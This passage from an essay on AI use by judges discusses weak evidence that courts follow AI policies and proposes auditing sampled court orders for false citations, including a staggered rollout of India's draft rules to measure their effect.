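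Existing surveys cover whether judges use AI, have a policy on it or have received training. The answers don't show whether judges verify the output, and adopting a policy is not evidence that it works. A court with strict rules may have no reported errors because its judges are careful or because nobody is looking for errors.

The JudgeGPT trial provides some indirect evidence about whether judges follow instructions. Trained judges kept asking the tool open legal questions even though their course had warned against it. The warning was only advice, and judges might take a binding rule more seriously. But the instructors had six lectures to explain the reasons for it, and most judges get much less explanation with a new policy.

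Courts could measure compliance with the most basic rule without seeing anyone's prompts. Auditors would draw random samples of orders published before and after a policy took effect, look up every citation and quotation, and count the orders with at least one that was false. Serious errors are presumably rare, so the samples would have to be large. If 2% of orders contained a false citation and the policy halved that, auditors would need about 2,300 orders from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Software could do most of the lookups, and people could check the citations it flagged.

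Simply comparing false citations before and after the rules take effect could mislead, because the tools may also be improving. India could avoid this problem if it adopts its draft regulations. The chief justice of each high court would choose when they take effect there, so auditors could compare courts that had adopted them with courts that had not. If false citations fell faster in the courts that adopted early, that would be some evidence that the rules were working. The evidence would be stronger if the Supreme Court assigned the starting dates at random.
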